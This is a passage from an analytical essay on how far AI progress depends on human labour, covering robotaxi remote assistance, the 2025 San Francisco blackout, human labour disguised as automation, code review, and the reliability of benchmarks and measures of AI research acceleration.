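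One company's growth can also come at its rivals' expense. Google left Scale AI after Meta agreed to buy 49% of it in 2025, and other customers followed. Silva cites reports that Google's $150 million made up about a fifth of Scale's income, which implies a total of around $750 million. Mercor's annualised revenue grew by more than that between February and June, so business lost by Scale cannot explain all of Mercor's growth. No public figure covers the whole trade or the staff whom developers employ directly. One widely quoted estimate values the entire labelling market at $1.2 billion in 2024 and $10.2 billion by 2034. That looks too low or too narrowly defined if Mercor alone had reached an annual rate of $2 billion by mid-2026.

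Investors expect demand to last. In November 2026, Foody announced that Mercor had raised $750 million at a $20 billion valuation. The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* reports that the company plans to open an Asian office in 2027, partly to reach Chinese developers.

Rising spending doesn't show that each unit of progress needs more human help. Developers may be buying more because better models bring in more revenue, or spending more because expert hours cost more than simple labels. The mix of work is also changing. Some researchers think practice environments will replace human feedback for certain tasks, and Mercor bought Deeptune expecting that market to grow. Such environments would move people from grading individual answers to building the software and checks that grade them. Reports attribute the job losses at Sama to a cancelled contract,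 not to the automation of simpler labelling.

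## The human work that keeps deployed systems running

After a system's release, people support it in three main ways. Some routinely review its output, like a programmer who reads every change an agent proposes before it goes into a product. Others handle exceptions, stepping in only when the system meets a case it can't settle. In some products, people do much of the work that customers or investors believe software is doing.

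Whether labour is disguised in this way depends on what a company tells people, not on the task. A clerk abroad who corrects a restaurant chain's drive-through orders does the same job whether or not the chain's investors know about her.

### What a robotaxi's remote assistants may do

Robotaxis are the best-documented example of exception handling, because regulators and a US senator have pressed the companies for details. When a driverless car's software can't determine how to proceed, it sends a question to a remote assistant, who looks at the scene on a screen and replies.

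In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies what these assistants may do. Most answered that the assistants give advice and never drive. Interiano (2026) wrote in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* that assistants for Aurora's driverless lorries can only supply information or suggestions, and that a lorry that gets no reply should still stay safe, for instance by pulling off the freeway. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, wrote in its letter that its assistants answer one car's question and then take the next from any car in the fleet. The questions range from whether a car is empty and clean to how to get round an obstacle, and the car's software can reject the answer.

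Tesla allows its assistants to do more, according to its letter. As a last resort, they may take direct control of a car moving at no more than 2 mph and drive it at up to 10 mph, so that a stranded car need not wait for someone to come and move it. Waymo has a tool that can move a stopped car onto the shoulder at 2 mph, but by February nobody had used it outside training. California's rules of April 2026 also separate advice from driving. According to Sidley's *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the rules set qualification and training standards for both remote drivers and remote assistants and require assistants to hold a driving licence, but only remote drivers need a special permit.

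A remote assistant's advice can still cause a dangerous manoeuvre. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026) cites a federal investigation which found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus that had its stop sign extended, after an assistant gave the car incorrect information. The software could have rejected the advice but didn't. One case is little evidence of how often this happens, but it shows that the car's own checks won't catch every human mistake.

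Markey's office also objects that about half of Waymo's assistants work in the Philippines and hold Philippine driving licences. A signal typically takes 250 milliseconds to travel between them and a car, compared with 150 for assistants in the United States. The extra tenth of a second probably matters little, since Waymo says a complete exchange takes seconds, including the time a person needs to look and answer. Unfamiliar road rules seem a more serious concern, although Waymo says it trains the assistants on them.

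Those few seconds do rule out remote help in avoiding a collision, as Waymo accepts. At 70 mph, a car travels more than 150 metres in five seconds. Andrew Hawkins of The Verge, interviewed in KJZZ's *Waymo pulled its driverless cars from all U.S. freeways. Here's why* (2026), gives this as one reason freeways are harder for robotaxis than city streets.

### How often people step in

The intervention rate is the number of times people step in, divided by the amount of work the system does. It might be interventions per trip, per thousand miles or per hundred tasks. To find the workload, we also need to know how long each intervention takes:

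average number of assistants busy = vehicles × interventions per vehicle per hour × hours per intervention

The intervention rate depends heavily on what counts as an intervention. A car may request help and then resolve the problem before anyone replies, or a human agent may confirm what the car was about to do anyway. Waymo says its cars resolve the vast majority of their requests before an agent answers. A company that counts answers could therefore honestly report a far lower rate than one that counts requests.

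In 2023, The New York Times reported that Cruise, the robotaxi company owned by General Motors, had 1.5 operations workers per vehicle and that they intervened every 2.5 to 5 miles. Kyle Vogt, Cruise's chief executive, replied that the mileage figure counted requests from the cars, many of which needed no human answer, and that cars received remote assistance 2–4% of the time. Cruise also said that it had one remote assistant for every 15 to 20 cars. These figures are compatible. If a car needs help 2–4% of the time, one constantly busy assistant could serve 25 to 50 cars, so Cruise had more assistants than the minimum. The other operations workers presumably did different jobs. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi service in December 2024.

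We know less about today's companies because all seven refused to tell Markey how often their assistants help. Waymo called the figures trade secrets and argued that the raw number of requests is "not material" to judging its cars. It said only that requests per mile had fallen over time.

Waymo did disclose its staffing, in the letter and in *Advice, not control* (2026). About 70 assistants were on duty at any time for some 3,000 vehicles, or one per 43. The cars provided over 400,000 rides and drove over four million miles a week. Seventy people on duty around the clock work 11,760 hours a week, which is at most 1.8 minutes per ride, or 10.6 seconds per mile, even if they are never idle. That is too little time for people to be secretly driving the cars. But the same average could mean a quick question every mile or a five-minute rescue every 28 miles, and the difference would matter to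 passengers. The 70 exclude the mechanics, cleaners and other staff who keep the fleet running, and Waymo says the assistants are a small part of its support workforce.

### Why requests that come together matter more than the average

A fleet of 1,000 vehicles that each needed three minutes of help every two hours would keep an average of 1,000 × 3/120 = 25 assistants busy. If the vehicles ran into trouble independently of one another, the number of assistants needed at any moment would vary by only about √25 = 5 either way, and a company with 40 on duty would run short about 0.2% of the time.

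Now a blackout multiplies the requests by 20, so the fleet needs 500 assistants but has 40. Each can handle 20 requests an hour, so together they can answer 800. If a thousand cars each need help again within minutes of every answer, nearly all of them would soon be in the queue, each waiting more than an hour.

A six-hour blackout once a year would raise the average number of assistants needed over the year from 25 to only 25.3. A regulator who saw just the annual intervention rate would hardly notice it. Halving the ordinary rate wouldn't prevent the jam, since the blackout would still require 250 assistants. The company would have to keep hundreds of people in reserve, take cars off the road quickly, or stop the cars from all requesting help with the same problem.

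#### The San Francisco blackout

A power cut on 20 December 2025 affected nearly a third of San Francisco and switched off many traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a request to a human assistant to confirm that it is safe to go, and wait for the reply. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a spike in these requests created a backlog.

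According to Waymo's filing to California's utilities regulator (Waymo, 2026), the cars had no notable trouble for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m. requests rose far above the usual level, and 55 minutes later Waymo suspended the service. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars operated in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in which they met the regulator's definition of being unable to proceed without outside help. Waymo says that some of these stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion, and that over 96% ended with the car driving on by itself.

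*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) calculates that the remaining 4% could still be as many as 64 cars that someone had to fetch. The agency identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars that afternoon and evening, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A stationary Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and others blocked fire crews and buses. Waymo knew of two cars that emergency workers had moved by hand, while the city's records show at least four. The city says its count is probably too low because its staff had more urgent work than writing reports.

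Waymo's other form of human support, its hotline, failed at the same time. Emergency dispatchers called it 31 times, for a total of two hours and 36 minutes, and spent most of that time on hold. One dispatcher was on the line for 53 minutes. According to a summary by the county transportation authority (SFCTA), Waymo apologised at a later city hearing and attributed the slow hotline to the same surge in requests.

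Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" and not a software failure in the cars. He is partly right, because the cars mostly handled dark signals correctly and did what their designers intended when unsure. But the designers made the cars depend on a person in a situation that would affect hundreds of them at once, whereas a human driver at a dark signal doesn't have to phone anyone. Stopping is also unsafe when the car blocks an ambulance. Stanford CIS, a centre for the study of internet law, noted that some robotaxis were blocking other robotaxis, so an assistant who dealt with each car separately might not be able to clear the street.

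Waymo has since added an alert that warns staff when requests about dark signals suddenly increase, and staff can now mark a whole region as blacked out. Chinmay Jain, a product director at Waymo, said in ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026) that cars in a marked region would not need to contact an assistant. One human decision can then replace thousands of answers, which is a much better remedy than hiring hundreds of people. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, told Markey that it monitors how busy its assistants are and will reduce the number of available cars if necessary.

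Each remedy deals with one kind of event, but the next event has often been different. On 4 July 2026, holiday traffic in San Francisco stalled for so long that idling Waymos ran out of battery and blocked the road (Trock, 2026, *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam*). In November, Waymo paused its service in the city after heavy rain left its cars stuck at flooded junctions (Engadget, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*).

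#### Cars that didn't ask

Remote assistance works only if the car detects that it needs help, so a poorly calibrated system can fail without requesting it. This seems to have happened on California's freeways. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* (2026) reports that three Waymos entered a closed construction zone on one freeway, and that another tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from all California freeways on 11 November. Waymo had already recalled nearly 3,900 cars in June to correct how they handled construction zones. After the ban, it also restricted freeway driving in its other cities and said that the incidents had caused no injuries or collisions.

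Hawkins thinks a human driver would have had no trouble in most of these situations, which makes them fair examples of brittleness. More assistants would not have helped a car that drove into the construction zone without requesting help. A low intervention rate can mean that a car rarely needs help, or that it rarely detects when it does. Distinguishing between the two requires a record of accidents and near misses alongside the rate.

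### Labour presented as automation

Amazon's Just Walk Out system lets shoppers leave a shop without stopping at a till, and charges them for the goods that cameras and sensors detect them taking. In 2024, The Information reported that people had reviewed about 700 of every 1,000 sales in 2022, when Amazon's target was 50. Amazon called this inaccurate and said that the workers mainly labelled video to improve the system, and confirmed purchases only in the small minority of visits where the software was unsure.

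Both accounts could be partly right, because labelling a recording and correcting a bill can look the same from outside. If customers would still have received correct bills on time without the reviewers, the reviewers were doing annotation for future versions. Otherwise, the shop depended on them. No publicly available figures show which was the case. Amazon dropped the system from its own Fresh supermarkets in the United States that year but kept selling it to other shops.

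Presto Automation, which sold a voice system that took orders at drive-through restaurants, is a clearer case. In December 2023, Bloomberg reported that, according to the company's filings, workers in places such as the Philippines helped with more than 70% of orders. Presto had advertised that the system handled over 95% of orders without help from restaurant staff, which can be true even if workers in another country are correcting most of them. In January 2025, the US Securities and Exchange Commission found that Presto had misled investors by claiming to eliminate human order-taking. The company settled without admitting or denying the findings and paid no fine.

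In April 2025, US prosecutors charged Albert Saniger, founder of the shopping app Nate, with fraud. The app promised to complete purchases on any website with one tap. According to the indictment, which gives only the prosecution's case, Saniger raised more than $40 million by telling investors that AI made the purchases, when the automation rate was effectively zero and hundreds of contractors in the Philippines typed in the orders. When The Information raised similar doubts in 2022, the company called them baseless.

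At least one maker of home robots says openly that people help operate them. The Norwegian-American company 1X began taking orders for NEO, a $20,000 humanoid robot, in October 2025. A Wall Street Journal reviewer found that a person wearing a headset controlled everything she saw the robot do. 1X says that owners can book a remote operator for chores NEO hasn't learned, that the operator can't connect without their approval, and that the recordings help train the robot. A buyer who reads this isn't being deceived, but a video of NEO loading a dishwasher isn't evidence that it can do so alone.

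These cases are better evidence about certain companies than about deep learning. Waymo's staffing figures rule out anything like the dependence on human labor alleged at Nate. The cases are still a good reason to ask who was operating the system in any demonstration and how many attempts it took.

### Reviewing what AI writes

In office work, human support is more often routine review. Programmers submit changes as pull requests, which a colleague reads and approves before the changes join the main program. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) studied 802 developers and found pull requests at 2.09 times the baseline. To spend as long on each review as before, a team would need more than twice as many reviewing hours; with the same hours, it could spend only about 48% as long on each. More pull requests don't necessarily mean more useful improvements, since developers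 can split the same work into smaller pieces.

Having to review an agent's work limits how much time it saves. Suppose a programmer needs an hour to make a change by hand. With an agent, she spends 5 minutes giving instructions and 15 minutes checking the result, and one time in five she has to discard it and make the change herself. Her average time is 5 + 15 + 0.2 × 60 = 32 minutes, so she works less than twice as fast, and a faster agent would not change that. She would save more time if the agent failed less often or if she could safely check less.

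Longer tasks also need human help. In *Research acceleration*, OpenAI said in September 2026 that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern", a system that does well-defined research tasks under human direction. Help Net Security reported that over half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours had needed human intervention. As with Cruise, this share doesn't show how much help people gave. A single message that takes two minutes to write would count, and a researcher would gladly write one to get a day's work done. But a success with help is weaker evidence of the agent's ability than a success without it, because the agent might otherwise have spent hours on the wrong problem.

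The port of Bun is strong evidence on the other side. Bun, which Anthropic bought in December 2025, runs JavaScript programs outside a web browser. AI agents working under one engineer ported its 535,496 lines of code in 11 days, or nearly 49,000 lines a day. Reading that many lines at one a second would take more than 13 hours a day, so the engineer can't have reviewed the work in the usual way.

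Porting suits this approach unusually well. The old program shows what the new one should do with any input, so software can do much of the checking. The human work already put into the original program and its tests also reduced the work people had to do during the port. Most jobs, such as writing a legal brief or designing a new product, lack such a complete reference for checking the result. Even so, the port is hard to reconcile with the view that human work must grow in step with an agent's output.

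### The supervisor who is seldom needed

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a difficulty with having people supervise automated systems in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial plants and other automated processes. Engineers automate a task because people do it less reliably, then ask a person to watch the machine and take over when it fails. But people lose skills that they don't practise, and they struggle to stay alert for more than about half an hour when almost nothing happens. The operator also has to take over when the process is behaving abnormally, without having followed it closely. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

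In experiments, people miss more targets when targets are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked volunteers to search cluttered images for a tool, a task similar to screening luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. A reviewer looking for errors in an AI system that is right 99 times in 100 is in much the same position, although she usually has more time and context.

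Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied whether 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres lost skill after the centres introduced AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. In examinations without the AI, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before its introduction and in 22.4% in the months afterwards. The study compared two periods and did not assign doctors at random, so a change in patients or workload could explain some of the drop.

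Programmers who use AI assistants may never learn to find faults in code, a skill that reviewers need. In an experiment published in January 2026, Shen and Tamkin, researchers working with Anthropic, had 52 programmers learn an unfamiliar software library. Those who could use an AI assistant scored 50% on a test afterwards, compared with 67% for those who couldn't, and the gap was widest on questions about finding faults. The exercise was short and the group was small, and programmers who asked the assistant for explanations did better than those who just took its code.

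Robotaxi companies avoid part of Bainbridge's problem by pooling their assistants. A single car may seldom need help, but an assistant who serves the whole fleet gets plenty of practice with ordinary requests. Waymo also trains its assistants on recordings of real events and recertifies them every six months. Pooling gives no practice with citywide emergencies, because they are rare even across a whole fleet, and Bainbridge warned that trainers can't simulate faults nobody has thought of. San Francisco has asked California's regulators to make robotaxi companies write emergency plans suited to the size of their fleets and rehearse them with the city on request.

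## What the measures of rapid progress show

On some of the hardest tests of AI, the best score has risen from near zero to near the maximum in little more than a year. ARC-AGI-2 consists of puzzles in which the solver must infer a rule from a few examples of coloured grids. FrontierMath Tier 4 is Epoch AI's collection of research-level mathematics problems. In SWE-bench Pro, a model must make real changes to existing programs.

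| Test | Earlier best score | Later best score |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | 3.0% (May 2025) | 92.5% (July 2026) |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | about 5% (July 2025) | 98% (September 2026) |
| SWE-bench Pro | 23.3% | 80.3% (eight months later) |

The 98% is OpenAI's own figure for its model GPT-6 Astra, but Epoch AI's figure of 97.6% is practically the same.

A test stops being informative once models reach the top of it, so Epoch AI also combines many tests into one Capabilities Index, estimating how hard each test is and how capable each model is at the same time. The scale has no natural zero, so only the gaps between scores are meaningful. By this measure, progress has sped up. The best score rose by 16.5 points in the 21 months from GPT-4 to OpenAI's o1 in December 2024, and by nearly 25 points in the next 21 months, to GPT-6 Astra.

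### Doubling times

METR's time horizon is the best-known evidence of rapid progress. METR recalculated the trend in January 2026 after revising its tasks. These are the doubling times of the 50% horizon, in days.

| Period | Original tasks | Revised tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 | 196 |
| Since 2023 | 165 | 131 |
| Since 2024 | 109 | 89 |

For the first row, METR had to reuse its old estimates for models from before 2023. The other rows show that the trend depends on the choice of tasks. The revised tasks lowered the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which makes the line between them steeper. Horizons grow about tenfold in a year if they double every 109 days, and about seventeenfold if they double every 89 days. Growth is very fast on either set of tasks, but forecasts several years ahead will differ greatly depending on which set they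 use.

METR (2026) later corrected a modelling mistake, which lowered its time-horizon estimates by up to 20% for recent models and by less for older ones. At the current pace, 20% is about a month of progress.

The scale is weakest at its upper end. METR timed people on only five of the 31 tasks expected to take a person eight hours or more, and the times for the rest are estimates. METR warns that horizons above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks, and it reports the horizon of Claude Mythos Preview, a model from early 2026, only as "at least 16 hours". Quoted horizons of 30 or 40 hours are extrapolated from other measures, such as the Capabilities Index.

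Equal proportional increases in the horizon also don't represent equal increases in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 26 models on 228 tasks and found that two-minute tasks are almost as hard for AI as 30-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. GPT-4o had a horizon of about 6 minutes and Claude 3.7 Sonnet one of 60, so some of the rapid growth between mid-2024 and early 2025 came from crossing the easier part of the scale. This doesn't explain the later growth from 60 minutes to 320 between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, which was 2.4 doublings in nine months over the harder part of the scale.

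The horizon is based on how long tasks take people, but it is often misread as how long a model can work unattended. One of the main contributors to the original research, writing for METR (2026), rejected this reading and said that many people overstate how precise the measurements are. METR's human times are for people with little background on the project, whom it compares to new hires, and an employee who knows the code might finish far sooner. METR also found that success rates fell substantially when people judged an agent's work as a whole instead of running automatic tests on it.

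### One model, two scores

ARC-AGI-3, the successor to ARC-AGI-2, is a set of small computer games without instructions. Players have to discover the goal and the controls by trial and error. The score compares the number of actions a model needs with the number people need. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for the same model on the same day with two different harnesses. Reasoning effort, in the first column, is a setting for how much the model thinks before it acts.

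| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

In the standard harness, the model can carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter uses memory features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It keeps the model's private reasoning from one move to the next and condenses the record when it gets too long. With these features and no extra reasoning, Astra did far better than in the standard harness at maximum effort. The best run with the adapter also cost less, at about $19,000 against $26,000 in the standard harness.

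OpenAI had already found a similar effect with an earlier model. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), Bigio and Sanders explain that the official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. Once the record of moves passed 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest ones. Keeping the reasoning and summarising the record raised the score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced only a sixth as much output. OpenAI was testing its own product, but ARC Prize's later results for Astra support the finding.

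ARC Prize uses the standard harness to compare developers on equal terms, and it thinks a future system with general intelligence should be able to solve the games that way. The adapter score is a better guide to what Astra can do in a product, because the adapter is closer to how OpenAI deploys its models. It also seems to give a fairer comparison with people, who don't forget their reasoning after each move.

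Comparing scores across the two harnesses is misleading. After Astra's release, many reports set its 99.9% beside GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, as if the whole difference were due to the newer model. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Sol's score came from the standard harness, and admits that TNW's own coverage had made the same comparison. On the standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still an eightfold increase within months.

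ARC Prize says that humans can solve all of the games, but this doesn't mean that every person solves all of them. OpenAI estimates from the game logs that the average human tester would score 48% on the public set. At maximum effort with the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the median successful player on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected people to stay ahead on this measure, because solving an unfamiliar game in few moves requires learning from little experience.

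This is strong evidence that current models can do more than repeat patterns from their training data. But it covers a narrow kind of novelty, because the games have fixed rules and a definite goal, and the same action in the same position always has the same effect. ARC Prize calls Astra a major advance but does not claim that it has general intelligence.

Some tests depend less on their harness. When METR moved its time-horizon tests to new software, Claude Opus 4.5's horizon on the original tasks fell from 289 minutes to 270, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 to 164. Both changes are small compared with METR's margins of error. A harness presumably matters most when it discards something the model needs later.

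### Faulty questions and leaked answers

SWE-bench Verified, an older programming test, has 500 problems from the history of 12 open-source projects. The model receives a description of a bug and the program from before the fix. Its answer counts as correct if the repaired program passes hidden tests. Three experts checked each problem before OpenAI published the collection in 2024.

OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) that it would stop reporting scores on the benchmark. It had re-examined 138 problems that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the problems, the hidden tests required a detail that the description didn't specify, such as a particular function name, and so rejected correct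 solutions. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description omitted, and another 5.1% had other faults.

Those flaws make models look less capable than they are. They affect about 82 problems, or 16% of the set, so a model that solved all the others but none of these would score about 84%. The best score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, which looked like a slowdown in AI progress but may have come largely from the limit these flaws put on scores. The 59.4% doesn't apply to the full 500 problems, because OpenAI deliberately picked ones that had been difficult for a model.

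Contamination has the opposite effect. The problems and their solutions are public, and developers train models on public code. OpenAI became suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. For one, the hidden tests required a setting that the description never mentioned, and the model's written reasoning showed that it had learned the setting from the program's release notes. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to prompt three models about each problem for up to 15 rounds. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could all reproduce the original fix or specific details of the description for at least some problems. OpenAI published examples but no overall rate, so nobody can correct past scores for contamination.

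OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then audited it too. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents investigated the flagged tasks and a researcher made the final decisions, judging 200 tasks broken, or 27.4% of the public set. In a separate review of the same 286 tasks, with five engineers per task, the engineers found 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

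Broken tasks can inflate a score as well as lower it. The best model passed 80.3% of the tasks, or about 587. If 30% of the tasks are broken, only about 512 are sound, so at least 75 of the passes must have been on broken ones. Some broken tasks have tests that check too little and accept unfinished work. The engineers named this as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, or about 69.

Faulty tasks cannot account for most of the rise on SWE-bench Pro. Even if the first model passed none of them and the latest passed all of them, success on the sound tasks would still have risen from 33% to 72% in eight months. Contamination could explain part of that rise, although OpenAI found fewer and milder cases than in SWE-bench Verified, and no model could reproduce a complete fix from memory.

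Mathematics tests have had similar trouble. In June 2026, Epoch AI corrected errors in 42% of FrontierMath problems and reduced Tier 4 from 50 problems to 43. The 5% and 98% scores therefore come from slightly different sets of problems. Faulty problems may have lowered the earlier models' scores by a few points, but they can't explain a gap of more than 90 points.

### Work without an answer key

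Most of these tests have answers that software can check, and developers can use the same kind of check to train models. Models may therefore improve faster on these tests than on work where success is harder to define. In November 2026, METR investigated this with a new set of tests that added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports the results, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) summarises them. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models did worse where the work called for judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

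The November 2026 edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates how often agents finish the company's own research tasks without help.

| Human time the task would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Agents' success rates varied widely by type of work. They succeeded in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but in only 35% of those that involved launching one and 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. These are internal estimates, and outsiders can't inspect the tasks.

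Ramez Naam, a writer sceptical of forecasts of imminent superintelligence, calculates in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that agents succeed 80% of the time on real tasks of up to about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Extrapolating from benchmarks gives limits 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. He also argues that the real limit at OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted.

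Part of that gap comes from how people measure task length. METR's times are for a competent outsider, and Naam notes that a specialist might need only a tenth as long. That difference alone could reduce the gaps to about threefold and fourfold. An 80% horizon is also very sensitive to tasks that agents fail for reasons unrelated to length. If one task in five is too vague for anyone to complete, no agent can reach 80% even on one-minute jobs. Naam adjusts for this, but the size of the adjustment is uncertain.

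The growth looks different nearer to 50% success. In October, agents did better on OpenAI's four-to-eight-hour tasks than they had in March on tasks half as long. If the odds of success fall steadily with each doubling of task length, as in METR's curve, the four percentages in the table imply that the task length agents can handle at a given success rate doubles every two and a half to five months, which is close to METR's pace. This calculation is rough and uses one company's estimates, and researchers may have changed which jobs they give to agents. Still, it suggests that benchmarks have overstated how well agents do real work more than how fast they are improving.

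A task that an agent completes is still only part of a finished product. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by as much as 180%, while the number of software releases rose by only 30% and downloads did not rise correspondingly. Such a large difference needn't mean that the extra code is worthless. If writing code takes up a share *s* of the work behind a release and AI makes it 2.8 times as fast, the speed of the whole process is

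1 / ((1 − *s*) + *s*/2.8)

times what it was. With *s* at 36%, that comes to 1.3, so a 30% rise is what one would expect if planning, testing and review take up the other 64% and go no faster. The flat downloads are harder to explain in this way. They may mean that the additional releases were less valuable to users, or simply that users have only so much time for new software.

Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents on work with no set answer. They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished research projects, so the models couldn't have seen the results. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected the findings in both cases. A second run of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol gave similar results. Two projects are too few to support a failure rate, and researchers may judge a rival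 attempt at their own question harshly. Still, the pattern matches METR's, in that the agents executed the work well but judged the value of their results poorly.

### Whether AI is speeding up AI research

Anthropic says that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February, as rated by the company's own models. It also says that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company adopted in May. In September, however, Anthropic found no sustained doubling of its rate of progress.

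Those statements are compatible. If Claude had done its 26% of the work instantly and the rest had gone at the old pace, the work as a whole would have gone only about 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). The true speedup could be larger because AI also helps with the tasks that people lead, but the share of work that AI leads is a poor measure of it.

An outside assessment, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), followed in November. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, examining internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. They concluded that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered anything from 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate plausible.

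The main evidence was Anthropic's version of the Capabilities Index. METR estimates that scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval, 1.5 to 2.8). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), other reasonable analyses of the data gave results between 1.1 and 2.9. Including models from every developer lowered the estimate to 1.4. Naam thinks much of Anthropic's acceleration came from catching up with its rivals, which would fit that lower figure. METR notes that the index favours tasks that are easy to check, and that progress in the comparison period may have been unusually slow.

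METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. If the pace has doubled, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.8 times the old rate. METR's total therefore comes close to contradicting Anthropic's September finding but doesn't flatly do so, because that finding concerned AI's contribution. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, goes further. In her view, quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic seems to have passed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in its own safety policy.

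Other explanations for the acceleration remain possible, though METR is confident that faster growth in computing power for training was not the cause. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who attribute much of the acceleration to faster growth in spending and other inputs, which can include staff, data and experiments. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that, in informal polls, the employees rated themselves about 12 times as productive with Anthropic's best internal model. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, partly because a company doesn't speed up as much as its individual employees do.

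Outsiders can't check most of this, because Anthropic removed the majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the decision, saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. He accepted that withholding them makes METR's work harder to verify. He also pointed to METR's conclusion that AI cannot yet, on its own, make the most important contributions to training a model. Anthropic's staff had similarly told METR that people lead their research, with a great deal of help from AI.

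## Whether brittleness and human support undercut the claims of progress

Critics argue from the failures of AI systems that claims of rapid progress are exaggerated, but they seldom state every step. The full argument is as follows.

1. Present AI systems fail under changes that leave the task the same.
2. These failures show that the systems lack the ability that people infer from their test scores.
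3. Much of what the systems do well is human work, which people either built in during training or supply while the systems run.
4. Neither weakness is shrinking as fast as test scores are rising.

Claims of rapid progress are therefore overstated.

The first three premises are about how good the systems are, and only premise 4 links them to the conclusion, which is about how fast the systems are improving. Suppose a system's real ability is its apparent ability multiplied by a fraction that allows for brittleness and human help. If apparent ability rises eightfold while the fraction stays at one half, real ability also rises eightfold. If the fraction falls from one half to one quarter, real ability still rises fourfold. Proving that every score is inflated therefore wouldn't be enough to show that progress is slow.

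People often go on to conclude from the same premises that AI will change the economy slowly and that its risks are small. The first conclusion needs a further premise about how technology spreads, and the second needs one about what causes harm.

### Where the critics and the developers stand

Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, comes closest to holding all four premises. Yet in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, written the day OpenAI launched the model, Marcus (2026) called it impressive and probably a genuine advance. He said nobody yet knew how robust its best abilities were, and called this "THE key question". He expected the model to do best where software can check the answers, and to have many problems with open-ended work.

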